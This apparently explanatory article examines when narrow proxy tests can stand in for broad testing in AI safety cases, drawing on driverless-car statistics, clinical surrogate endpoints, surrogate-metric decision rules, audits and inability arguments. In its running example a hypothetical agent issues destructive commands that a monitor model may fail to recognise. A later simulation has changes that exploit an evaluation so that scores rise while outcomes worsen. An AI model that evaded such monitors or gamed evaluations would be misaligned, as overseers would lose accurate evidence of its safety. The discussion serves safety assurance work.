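# When narrow proxy evaluations can replace broad testing in AI safety cases

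## Safety cases, proxy evaluations and the cost of broad testing

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The format comes from industries such as aerospace, rail and nuclear power. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) proposed using it for advanced AI. A developer would list the outcomes it must prevent, such as a model's weights leaving the company's servers, and argue that each is unlikely enough over the deployment period. As an example, they cap the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%.

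Such a claim covers a great deal of future use, usually much more than the tests behind it. A developer may have tested one part of the system, the whole system in a simulation, or last year's version. These narrower tests are proxy evaluations. Their results stand in for a broad test, which covers the whole system over the range of conditions in which people will use it. Developers rely on proxies because broad testing is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. It is hard to know when a proxy result is good enough to skip the broad test.

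### The parts of a safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts that most versions of a safety case share. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, such as "the model cannot perform this harmful task". Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as test results, operating data or simulation output. The argument is the rule that explains why the evidence supports the claim. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt the claim, a piece of evidence or the argument that links them.

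A hypothetical software company wants to let an AI agent read code, run commands and repair faults on its customers' servers. The company worries that the agent will delete or overwrite data that nobody asked it to touch. This is the target outcome, the real-world failure that the safety claim is about. As a safeguard, the company adds a monitor, a second model that reads each command before it runs and blocks the destructive ones.

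- **Claim:** the agent destroys data in at most 1 in 10,000 sessions.
- **Evidence:** the agent, working without the monitor on a copy of a server, issued no destructive command in 300 sessions. The monitor, given 300 destructive commands from old logs, blocked them all.
- **Argument:** each result suggests a failure rate below 1 in 100. Data is lost only if the agent issues a destructive command and the monitor misses it, and 1/100 times 1/100 is 1/10,000.
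- **Defeaters:** the old logs came from a different agent, whose commands may have been easier to recognise. And the multiplication holds only if the monitor is no worse on the commands this agent actually issues than on the ones in the logs.

The last defeater is the most serious because it could make the claim false even if both tests were flawless. If the agent's rare destructive commands are exactly the kind the monitor cannot recognise, the monitor adds no protection, and the evidence supports only a rate of 1 in 100, which is a hundred times the claimed figure.

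### Kinds of proxy

The company's test of the monitor is a component test, like those car makers run on curtain airbags. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, describes how engineers measure an airbag's inflation time and fill capacity over a range of temperatures and impacts, and also run crash tests in a laboratory. According to the report, this works because an airbag is fairly simple and engineers can define and recreate its operating conditions. Neither is true of a self-driving car in traffic or an agent on a stranger's server.

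The copied server is a simulation. Simulations let testers stage events that are too rare or too harmful to wait for. Waymo, Google's driverless-taxi affiliate, reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

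A third kind of proxy replaces the task with a safer or easier one, since testers cannot ask a model to carry out a real attack to see whether it can. In what Clymer and colleagues call inability arguments, a red team (testers who play the attacker) works out how someone could cause the harm, then designs "proxy tasks" so that a model that fails them could not carry out the plan either. The published safety case template for cyberattacks, which a later section examines, has this form.

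Testers can also run a sample of a larger test set and use ordinary statistics to draw conclusions about the full set. Researchers can check these conclusions against the full set, as *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) does with 4,961 recorded sessions from the SWE-Chat dataset. Each of its 1,000 simulated evaluations draws 3,000 sessions at random, with replacement, and uses the failure modes seen exactly once to bound the chance that the next session will show a failure mode not yet seen. Because the full set is known, researchers can compare the bound with the true chance.

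Finally, a developer can use results from an earlier model as a proxy for testing the new one. Waymo's crash statistics, for example, pool the miles driven by all its software releases, because splitting them by release would leave too few miles for a reliable comparison.

"Narrow" and "broad" are relative terms, since a broad test is itself a proxy for deployment. Clymer and colleagues give two reasons why test results may not match what happens in deployment. One is distribution shift, where test conditions differ from those of use. For example, users taken together may put far more effort into breaking a model's safeguards than its evaluators did. The other is what they call black swans, inputs too rare for any test to sample but common enough to turn up among millions of users. Waymo's hundreds of millions of miles on public roads are also only a proxy, since they come from cities without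 appreciable snowfall, and its comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. For some AI systems, no broad test exists. Lee and colleagues point out that where nobody can establish the right answer, evaluators already infer safety from proxy measures such as expert consensus or risk scores.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

Part of the cost of broad testing is equipment, staff and risk. Another part is arithmetic, and no budget removes it. Suppose that a system fails in a fraction p of trials and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that still fits a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

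(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. A failure rate above 3/n would have produced at least one failure with more than 95% probability, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the first two values in the table below; the others follow from the same formula.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
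|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

The software company's 300 sessions were therefore just enough to support a bound of 1 in 100. To support its claim of 1 in 10,000 directly, it would have to run the agent and monitor together for about 30,000 sessions, with a person or a reliable program checking each for lost data. If one failure occurred, it would need about 47,000 sessions. Its two component tests took 600 trials, one-fiftieth as many, but gave slightly lower confidence because both bounds must hold at once. This reduction depends entirely on multiplying the two bounds.

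More common harms take fewer prompts to rule out. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) stresses that 299 clean prompts are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 100, and AdvBench, a common benchmark of harmful requests, has 520. By the paper's formula, it takes 458 clean prompts to shift the odds tenfold in favour of a harm rate of 1 in 200 over one of 1 in 100, and about 46,000 to do the same for 1 in 20,000 over 1 in 10,000.

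These numbers all assume that the trials are independent and resemble the use in question. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials often share a setup or an operator, and that a bound from one set of conditions does not apply to another. Developers' published zeros are even harder to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) collected the earliest document from each of several developers that reported a zero or near-zero result. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic's counted tasks on which the model had 30 attempts each, and Google's Gemini report allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on difficulty. None of these counts can be used as n in the formula. With one document per developer, the audit cannot establish how common the practice is, but it does show that a report may give "0%" without a usable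 number of trials. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports a zero more carefully. Its protocol falsely admitted none of 20 components, and the paper gives this as a rate of up to 13.9%, against a tolerance of 20% fixed in advance.

### The mileage problem

The best-known application of the rule is to driverless cars. Kalra and Paddock asked how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died, which is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate shows that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

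That is the easiest case because it assumes a perfect record. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before release, and that developers would need other methods, such as simulation.

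Ten years later, the miles have been driven. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, up from more than 220 million at the end of March. At that pace, it would have passed 275 million in July. But Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) counts three fatal collisions that involved Waymo cars, none of them considered the car's fault. In one, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw him against an empty Waymo. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a death of this kind in Dallas in August, after the June cut-off. If the other two collisions fall within the 271.3 million miles and count, the 95% upper bound is about 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, roughly twice the human death rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Excluding them because the Waymo was not to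 blame would require a human benchmark that also excludes blameless drivers. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to detect a significant difference in deaths.

The company can show a difference in more common events. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a similar gap over about 50 million driverless miles, with injury crashes 81% below the human rate (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*). Kalra and Paddock had foreseen that such a comparison would be feasible, since 3.9 million miles without an injury are enough to bound the injury rate at the human level. But using the injury figures as evidence about deaths means using a surrogate, a measurement in place of the outcome of interest. The theory of when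 that is legitimate comes from clinical trials (see the next section).

The broad evidence from these miles also came too late to inform the decision to release the cars, because it was collected once they were on the road. Waymo calls its crash data retrospective and relies on a safety case before each release.

### False reassurance and false alarm

A proxy can give false reassurance, indicating safety when the system would fail the broad test, or a false alarm, indicating danger when the system would pass. These are Type I and Type II errors, respectively, when the null hypothesis is that the system is unsafe. Kalra and Paddock apply the same distinction to autonomous vehicles, where data may suggest that the vehicles outperform human drivers when they do not, or fail to show a real advantage.

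False alarms are less of a problem for a safety claim than false reassurance, because the developer can correct them. When a proxy raises a false alarm, the developer can run the broad test and learn that nothing was wrong, though this takes time and money. After false reassurance, nobody runs the broad test, so the first sign of the error is likely to be the harm itself. Suppose a company checks 100 releases of its agent, of which 10 would fail the broad test. Its proxy flags 8 of those 10, and also 9 of the 90 that would pass. If the company runs the broad test only on flagged releases, it runs 17 tests instead of 100. The 9 false alarms lead to unnecessary tests, and the 2 failing releases that the proxy missed go to customers.

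False alarms still matter, and Kalra and Paddock call the corresponding error serious because it could delay a beneficial technology and leave people exposed to human drivers for longer. A proxy that flags nearly everything also saves almost nothing. Strict broad tests produce false alarms too, because they can fail agents whose true failure rate is acceptable. An agent that destroys data in 1 in 20,000 sessions is twice as safe as the company's claim requires, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 sessions without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would have to be nearly sixty times as safe as the claim requires.

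### Three uses of a proxy

How much a falsely reassuring result matters depends on how the developer uses it. The most modest use is as additional evidence. The company runs its 30,000 sessions and reports the monitor's score beside them, and if the score is misleading, the sessions still support the claim. The developer can also use a proxy to decide what to test next. If the monitor struggles with database commands, the company gives more of its sessions to database work. A misleading score then wastes effort and may leave a weak spot undertested, but the company still runs the broad test, which may catch the failure.

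The only disputed use of the proxy evaluations is to replace the broad test. In that case, the company reports the two component results and never runs the 30,000 sessions. Its safety case must then also claim that an agent and a monitor that pass separately would pass together. The 600 trials provide no evidence for this claim, because none of them tested the monitor on commands from this agent.

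## When a change in the proxy predicts a change in the outcome

The company could look for that evidence in its earlier releases. If the releases that did better on the two component tests also lost less data in full sessions, the next release's component results would give some indication of what a broad test would find. Medical statisticians judge surrogates in much the same way. They adopted this method because an earlier one, which needs only a single trial, proved hard to use.

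### A surrogate that misled doctors

People whose hearts produce many extra beats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s, doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats, and it seemed reasonable to expect fewer deaths as a result. The *Preliminary report* (1989) of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) noted that nobody knew whether the drugs saved lives. To find out, the investigators took patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo.

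The researchers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, early because too many treated patients were dying. In the final count, which Journal Watch (1991) summarised, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of 10 months, against 26 of 743 (3.5%) on placebo. That is about one additional death for every 21 people treated. According to the review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, treated patients were 3.6 times as likely to die of an arrhythmia, which doctors had hoped the drugs would prevent.

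Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines it as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate, and better surrogate values go with better outcomes, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. This can happen when the treatment also affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate. It can also happen when the surrogate and the outcome share a cause. For example, heart damage might produce extra beats and also make the heart likely to stop, and suppressing the beats would not repair the damage. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that Prentice's statistical model (below) leaves out such shared causes. A third possibility is that the treatment improves the surrogate in some patients while the surrogate affects the outcome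 only in others.

The software company could run into the first problem. A stricter monitor would score better because it would block more of the destructive commands in the old logs. But if the agent responds to a blocked command by trying several others that are harder to recognise, the stricter monitor could lead to more data loss.

### Prentice's criterion

In 1989, the year of CAST's preliminary report, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a definition of a valid surrogate. As *Informed decision‐making*, a review of surrogacy statistics, explains, a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Prentice turned this into conditions that researchers can check against data. The surrogate must predict the outcome. And once researchers know the surrogate's value, knowing the treatment must tell them nothing more about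 the outcome. Prentice wrote the second condition in terms of failure rates over time. For a simple outcome Y, a surrogate S and a treatment T, it becomes:

P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

In CAST, this condition would mean that patients with the same number of extra beats had the same risk of death, whether or not they took the drug. If that had been true, and fewer beats meant a lower risk, deaths would have fallen in the treated group. Deaths rose, so the condition must have failed. For the software company, it would mean that releases with the same component scores lose data equally often, whatever else differs between them.

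This is hard to confirm from one trial because the condition requires that no difference remain, and a small trial will often miss a difference that exists. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* gives this lack of statistical power as a main reason researchers moved to other methods. A 2024 checklist for trial protocols, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, describes the criteria as "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice".

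Large online experiments have the same difficulty. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, studied the surrogate index, which uses early signals, such as website visits, to predict a later outcome, such as a purchase. The method relies on a version of Prentice's condition. On data from an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, its estimate of the campaign's effect was off by 24.9%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7.2% of the time. A check that compares the index with an estimator that does not need the condition raised a warning in only 11% of random splits of the data. The check did detect the problem in an advertising dataset of 14 million users. In Chen's simulations, however, some violations of the condition were big enough to ruin the estimate but too small to detect, and larger samples shifted this range towards smaller violations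 without eliminating it.

### From one trial to many

Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and their colleagues compared trials with each other, rather than asking whether the surrogate accounts for the treatment effect among the patients of one trial. For each trial, researchers estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome. They plot each trial as a point on a graph and measure how closely the points follow a line, usually with the trial-level R², the share of the variation in outcome effects that the surrogate effects explain. An R² of 1 means that the effect on the surrogate exactly predicts the effect on the outcome.

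Showing that a change in the proxy predicts a change in the outcome requires a collection of trials that measured both. A developer who wants to skip broad tests of future model changes must therefore have already run a good number of them on similar changes.

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, applies the trial-level approach to products built on large language models. Product teams often score a change, such as a new prompt or a different model, on a fixed set of tasks before they release it. They can then run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, asks when a good score is enough to skip the A/B test. The paper's running example is a customer support agent. The evaluation measures whether the agent's replies resolve customers' tickets correctly, and the outcome is whether the tickets stay resolved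 for seven days without the customer returning or a human taking over.

The paper's outcomes are all commercial: engagement, revenue and resolution rates. Schultzberg does not test any claim about safety. Applying the method to a safety case means replacing the A/B test with the broad test, and the resolution rate with a measure such as the rate of data loss.

### Four levels of validity

People who call an evaluation "valid" may mean quite different things. Schultzberg separates four levels:

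| Level | Question | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Does the evaluation score single outputs as a person would? | Agreement between an automated judge and human labels |
| Cross-system | Does it rank different models as people would? | Benchmark scores compared with human preferences |
| Unit | Within one trial, does the surrogate account for the whole treatment effect? | Surrogate and outcome measured on the same users |
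| Trial | Across many changes, do effects on the evaluation predict effects on the outcome? | Past changes with both effects measured |

Developers usually present evidence at the output and cross-system levels, but a decision to skip the A/B test needs evidence at the trial level. Prentice's condition applies at the unit level. Developers often cannot check it for an offline evaluation, because the evaluation scores the system's outputs on set tasks, while the outcome is measured in users who never saw those tasks.

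Schultzberg uses two constructed examples to prove that an evaluation can pass at the unit level but fail at the trial level, and vice versa. In one, every change raises the evaluation score by either 1 or 2 points, and a coin toss decides whether the change raises or lowers the outcome by 1 point. Within each trial, a user's outcome depends on the treatment only through the score, so Prentice's condition holds exactly. But higher scores go with better outcomes in half of the trials and with worse outcomes in the other half. Someone who knows that a new change raised the score by 2 points therefore has only a 50% chance of guessing correctly whether it helped.

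In the other example, every change has exactly the same effect on the score as on the outcome, so the effect on the score always correctly predicts the direction of the effect on the outcome. But each user's score is a noisy measure of the change's effect, and the outcome has separate noise. Knowing which version a user had therefore still helps to predict that user's outcome after the score is known, so Prentice's condition fails in every trial.

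The coin-toss example works because the slope linking score to outcome differs from one change to the next. If the slope were positive and the same for every change, then under Prentice's condition the effect on the outcome would be proportional to the effect on the score. A single trial can't show that the slope is the same across changes, however many users take part. So even a thorough study of one release of the company's agent would not show that component scores can be trusted for the next release.

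### The rule for shipping, dropping or testing

Schultzberg then turns a record of past changes into a decision rule. The rule assumes that the new change comes from the same population as the past ones, and that the true effects across this population follow a two-dimensional normal distribution. Write μ_S and μ_Y for the average effects on the evaluation and the outcome, Ω_SS and Ω_YY for the variances of those effects, and Ω_SY for their covariance, which must be positive here. The new change's evaluation result has a standard error σ. If the evaluation shows a gain of x, the predicted effect on the outcome is:

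m(x) = μ_Y + [Ω_SY / (Ω_SS + σ²)] × (x − μ_S)

The true effect varies around this prediction with a residual variance of:

v = Ω_YY − Ω_SY² / (Ω_SS + σ²)

A noisier evaluation has a larger σ, which pulls the prediction towards the average and increases the residual variance. The probability that the change fails to improve the outcome is Φ(−m(x)/√v), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The team chooses an error limit α and takes the matching normal quantile z, which is 1.645 for a limit of 5%. It then decides as follows:

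- **Ship** without an A/B test if m(x) ≥ z√v.
- **Drop** the change if m(x) ≤ −z√v.
- **Run the A/B test** in all other cases.

In the support-agent example, the average change improves the evaluation by 0.5 percentage points and the outcome by 0.05. The variances of these effects are 4 and 0.09, the trial-level R² is 0.6, and the evaluation has a standard error of 1 point. The covariance is then √(0.6 × 4 × 0.09) ≈ 0.465, so each additional point on the evaluation predicts 0.465/(4 + 1) ≈ 0.093 points on the outcome. The residual variance is 0.09 − 0.216/5 = 0.0468, which gives a standard deviation of 0.216. With a 5% limit, the predicted effect must reach 1.645 × 0.216 ≈ 0.356 points. Solving 0.05 + 0.093(x − 0.5) = 0.356 gives a shipping threshold of x ≈ 3.79 points on the evaluation, which matches the figure in the paper.

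Evaluation results have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of √5 ≈ 2.24, so only 7.1% of changes clear the threshold and ship. Another 2.5% score below −3.87 and are candidates for dropping. The remaining 90.4% still need an A/B test. Even a gain of 3 points, well above the mean, leaves an almost 10% chance that the change does nothing or makes the outcome worse.

The next table uses Schultzberg's exact results to show how the share of changes that need the full test depends on the strength of the relationship and on the error limit.

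| Trial-level R² | Gain needed to ship at a 5% limit | Still tested, 5% limit | Still tested, 10% limit | Still tested, 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.28 points | 99.4% | 97.0% | 84.3% |
| 0.6 | 3.79 points | 90.4% | 80.5% | 60.5% |
| 0.9 | 2.35 points | 68.6% | 56.7% | 39.4% |

Even at an R² of 0.9, more than two-thirds of changes need the test at the 5% limit. Many changes have effects close to zero, and a small remaining error is enough to hide whether such an effect is positive or negative. (How many broad tests a correlated simulator can save when the aim is to estimate a failure rate is a separate calculation, which a later section works through.)

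The rule limits the probability that a change makes the outcome worse, which is slightly different from what a safety case needs to show. The software company claims at most one loss of data in 10,000 sessions, and a release can lose data less often than its predecessor and still exceed that rate. The rule also counts a slight deterioration and a disastrous one as the same error. Among changes that ship at the 5% threshold, 2.5%, or one in 40, fail to improve the outcome. A product team can probably accept that if the damage is a small fall in resolved tickets.

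### Estimating the relationship from past releases

The example takes the R² of 0.6 as known, but a real team must estimate it from past results, in which both the evaluation and outcome measurements are noisy. Suppose each past evaluation has a standard error of 1 point and each A/B test has a standard error of 0.3 points. The true effects then account for 4/(4 + 1) = 80% of the variance in the measured evaluation effects and 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09) = 50% of the variance in the measured outcome effects. From its raw records, the team would calculate an R² of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, and it might abandon a useful evaluation because of this noise.

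Schultzberg's correction subtracts the known measurement variances from the observed ones before calculating R². In simulations with 200 past changes, a true R² of 0.5, and as much noise as signal in both the proxy and the outcome, the uncorrected estimate was too low by 0.37 on average and the corrected one was too high by 0.03. A single corrected estimate was still typically off by about 0.17, and this uncertainty carries over to shipping decisions. With the rate of wrong decisions limited to 5%, a rule fitted to 200 past changes had an average rate of 3.0%, but it exceeded the limit in 13% of the simulated histories. With 100 past changes, it exceeded the limit in 20%.

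Rare failures make this much harder. Suppose the software company compares two versions of its agent over 30,000 sessions each, and both lose data in about 1 in 10,000 sessions. The standard error of the difference is about 0.8 losses per 10,000 sessions, nearly as large as the rate itself. A record of 200 such comparisons would take 12 million sessions, and each measured difference would still be mostly noise. The company could instead measure a more common event, such as the monitor blocking a destructive command, but that event would itself be a surrogate for lost data, as injury crashes are for deaths in Waymo's records.

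The correction also depends on how the team collected its data. If the evaluation and the outcome come from the same sessions, their errors are likely to be correlated, which can look like a real relationship. In Schultzberg's simulations, an error correlation of 0.5 caused a true R² of 0.6 to be estimated as 0.98, and 11.6% of shipped changes were mistakes, above the limit of 10%. Earlier screening can also inflate the estimate. Many teams A/B test only changes that have passed an informal offline check, so their records leave out the low scores. In one of Schultzberg's examples, this raises the corrected estimate to 1, a perfect relationship, when the true value is 0.6. A team that knows the old screening rule can correct for it.

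### Which changes belong together

All of this assumes that the past changes and the new one are of the same kind. Mixing different kinds can create a relationship that exists in none of them. Schultzberg constructs two groups of changes, one with low average effects on both the evaluation and the outcome, and the other with high average effects on both. Within each group, the evaluation doesn't predict the outcome, yet the pooled data have an R² of 0.81 because the groups' averages differ.

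A more realistic simulation mixes prompt edits, with an R² of 0.72, and model swaps, with an R² of 0.02, giving a pooled R² of 0.27. When Schultzberg applied the pooled rule to model swaps with a 5% limit, 10.6% of the swaps it shipped were mistakes. A rule fitted to model swaps alone would have required a gain of 13.5 points and sent every swap to a test. Teams therefore have to decide which changes count as the same kind before they look at the results. The usual way to validate a benchmark is to compare scores across very different models, which Schultzberg considers the extreme case of pooling.

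A hidden group is more dangerous because nobody knows to separate it. In one simulation, one change in five came from a group in which the evaluation was only weakly related to the outcome. The estimated overall R² was about right (0.34, against a true value of 0.33), yet 26% of shipped changes were mistakes, when the limit was 10%. This is probably the paper's most worrying result for a safety case, because a developer could accurately estimate how well its proxy works overall and still be wrong about the changes it ships.

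CAST enrolled people who had recently had a heart attack, but doctors later applied its result to patients with other kinds of heart disease. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that this went well beyond the evidence. Applying a finding of harm to a new group requires as much care as applying a reassuring one, though an error here has a different consequence, which is that patients may miss a treatment that would have helped them.

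### When the judge is less accurate on the new version

Many evaluations use a language model as the judge. If the judge makes errors at the same rate on the old and new versions, the measured effect shrinks but keeps its direction. For example, if a judge recognises 90% of good replies and 95% of bad ones, the measured difference is 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 85% of the true difference, so a gain of 2 points appears as 1.7. If this factor is the same for every change, the trial-level R² does not change.

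Now suppose the judge recognises only 87% of the good replies from the new version, perhaps because it is less accurate on their style. If 65% of the new replies are good, the judge misses another 0.03 × 65 = 1.95 points of good replies. The reported effect is 1.7 − 1.95 = −0.25 points, so a real improvement looks like a slight decline. Running more tasks only makes the team more certain of the wrong answer. To find the bias, people have to label a sample of outputs from both versions and measure the judge's accuracy on each.

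The bias produces a false alarm in this example, but it could easily produce false reassurance in a safety evaluation. If the judge is used to detect damage in session logs, and it misses more of the damage done by the new agent, the new agent will seem safer than it is.

### How well proxies have predicted real product outcomes

Schultzberg tried the full procedure on the Upworthy Research Archive, a public collection of headline experiments from a news site. In each experiment, the site showed different headlines for the same article to randomly chosen readers and counted clicks. Excluding tests with faulty randomisation or too few readers left 183 independent headline changes. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get.

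The ratings and the click rates were both fairly precise, so noise could not have hidden a strong relationship, yet the corrected R² was only 0.023. At a 10% error limit, a headline would have needed a gain of 134 points to ship without an A/B test, on a scale where the largest possible gain is 100. The rule sent all 183 changes to a test, as it should when a proxy is poor. But this proxy was a poor match from the start, since a headline can attract clicks by withholding information. The result is therefore weak evidence about evaluations that measure something closer to the outcome.

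Evaluations designed for the product predict outcomes somewhat better, but the evidence is inconclusive. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares five offline benchmarks with the results of full A/B experiments for 20 candidate models. Some benchmark scores changed along with the A/B results. For example, one benchmark's score for undesirable suggestions corresponded to changes in how often users dismissed suggestions. The paper concludes that the data support hypotheses about particular outcomes but do not validate using the benchmarks to rank models by how they will perform with users.

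Such gaps arise partly because users respond to the model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows mathematically that if people write different prompts for a new model, a benchmark with fixed prompts and a live A/B test measure different quantities. The two can still rank the models in the same order, and the paper gives a condition under which they must. A platform that cannot argue that this condition holds needs a live experiment. The software company could face the same problem if its customers give riskier jobs to a more capable agent.

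*PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) cites a more encouraging result, a Netflix study of 200 A/B tests in which predictions from 14 days of data were 95% consistent with outcomes after 63 days. However, precision for launch decisions was 79%, so about one in five of the launches recommended using the proxy was wrong. In Amudala's own tests, early signals agreed almost perfectly with later outcomes, but 50 of the 80 simulated experiments were random slices of one advertising trial. Those 50 all tested the same treatment, so their agreement cannot show that the proxy would correctly predict the effect of a different one.

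*proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes six applications at Meta of a tool that checks proxies at several levels, including whether the relationship between proxy and outcome holds across experiments. Four applications ended with a proxy that passed, in one case after adjustment, and these proxies now serve about 7,500 experiments a year. In the other two, the checks rejected every candidate. These results suggest that replacing a slow outcome with a proxy can work at scale when a company has many past experiments. However, Meta's proxies mostly stand in for outcomes that the company can eventually observe, while a safety case often concerns an outcome that the developer hopes never to observe.

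### Skipped tests and random audits

Once a team starts using the rule, it runs A/B tests only on changes with middling scores. Changes with very good scores ship without a test, so nobody measures whether they helped. If very good scores stop leading to good outcomes, the harm will occur among the changes that the team no longer tests.

Schultzberg proves that the data from the tested changes are consistent with any rate of mistakes among shipped changes, from none to all of them. No statistical method can narrow that range without results from the shipped changes.

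In a simulation of this problem, a team considers 150 changes in each period, with a 10% error limit. From the seventh period on, changes that score very well do so by exploiting the evaluation, and further gains in score beyond 2 points make the outcome worse. The team still ships about 19 changes per period, but about 6 of them (31%) are now mistakes. A monitor on the remaining A/B tests detects the problem in only 1.7% of runs.

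The remedy is to run the A/B test on some of the changes that would otherwise have shipped untested. These must be chosen at random so that they represent all such changes. With 40% of them audited, the same kind of monitor detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically 3.5 periods after it began. By then the team had audited roughly 27 changes, at about 8 per period. This also reduced the number of harmful changes shipped after the break from 59 per run to 23.

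In Schultzberg's version, the audit runs alongside the release, so it causes no delay. That suits a support agent, where a bad change leaves some tickets unresolved. For a failure that a developer must prevent altogether, the audit would have to come before the release and would delay every randomly selected change. The developer would still skip the broad tests on the other changes.

### What an audit costs

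*When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) works out how much testing an audit needs. Ma and Zhao study design search in chemistry, materials science and machine learning, where a predictive model picks promising candidates and an expensive experiment establishes how good they are. As with Schultzberg, applying their work to safety extends it. They prove that checking whether the model got one close comparison right costs as much as settling the comparison by experiment. A model can therefore save money only if one audit covers many later decisions.

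The audit must also examine the candidates the model selects, because selection favours candidates whose scores are too high by chance. If a team tries 100 equally good prompts on an evaluation with a standard error of 1 point, the winner will on average score about 2.5 points above its true value. An audit of randomly chosen prompts would miss this bias. Ma and Zhao's audit instead lets the model choose from a fresh pool of candidates, tests the choice by experiment, and repeats. It needs about 300 rounds without a failure to establish with 95% confidence that the model's choices fail at most 1% of the time.

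At the software company's target of 1 in 10,000, the audit would need as many rounds as the broad test it is supposed to replace. It could save testing only if its result were reused across several releases. But Ma and Zhao consider an audit's result valid only until somebody retrains the model or the candidates change, and both happen regularly in AI development.

Weaker guarantees require fewer tests. In one set of experiments, each licence took 120 tests and allowed up to 20% of the model's choices to fall below a specified level of quality. All 12 original licences held, as did all 24 that the researchers renewed with another 120 tests each after changing the task used to measure quality. A stricter licence, which guaranteed that the model would rarely miss a clearly better candidate among 100, needed at least 5,990 tests. In a search for 100 good designs, where a licence was good enough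 for the purpose, the total number of experiments fell by a factor of 14, even counting those for the audit and for training the model.

Those savings come from searches in which any good design is acceptable. Ma and Zhao prove that predictions save nothing when the task is to certify the best item on a fixed list and the items share no structure, because each item then needs its own experimental evidence. A developer deciding whether to approve one particular release is closer to this case. Schultzberg's rule can skip tests only because it assumes shared structure, meaning that past changes are informative about the new one. Ma and Zhao's experiments give a reason to check that assumption. They built two models with the same method, and each overestimated about 25% of randomly chosen candidates. But when they took each model's top-rated candidate from 1,000, it was never overestimated with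 one model and always overestimated with the other.

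## Proxy tasks as evidence that a model cannot cause a harm

The methods in the previous section require a record of past cases in which someone measured both the proxy and the outcome. No such record exists for AI-assisted attacks on power grids, and nobody would run the attacks to create one. Developers therefore often rely on the inability argument from the first section, citing a model's failure at safer proxy tasks as evidence that it could not help with such an attack.

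*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes inability as the simplest and best understood argument that a model will not behave in a certain way. The developer does not have to show that its safeguards work or that the model has good intentions, because a model without the ability cannot cause the harm either way.

### From a risk model to a test score

Goemans and colleagues start from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and divide it into smaller claims until a test result can support each one. For one kind of attack, the steps are:

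1. The developer describes a risk model, which consists of an attacker, a method and a target. In the example, a person without technical expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit security flaws in critical national infrastructure.
2. It states the capability that this would require. The AI model would have to raise the non-expert to the level of the next tier of attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice".
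3. It chooses proxy tasks. These are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. One set tests whether the model can find flaws, and another tests whether it can exploit them.
4. It sets a threshold, based on how well an apprentice with only an internet search engine would do on the same challenges.
5. It runs the tests and reports that the model scored below the threshold.

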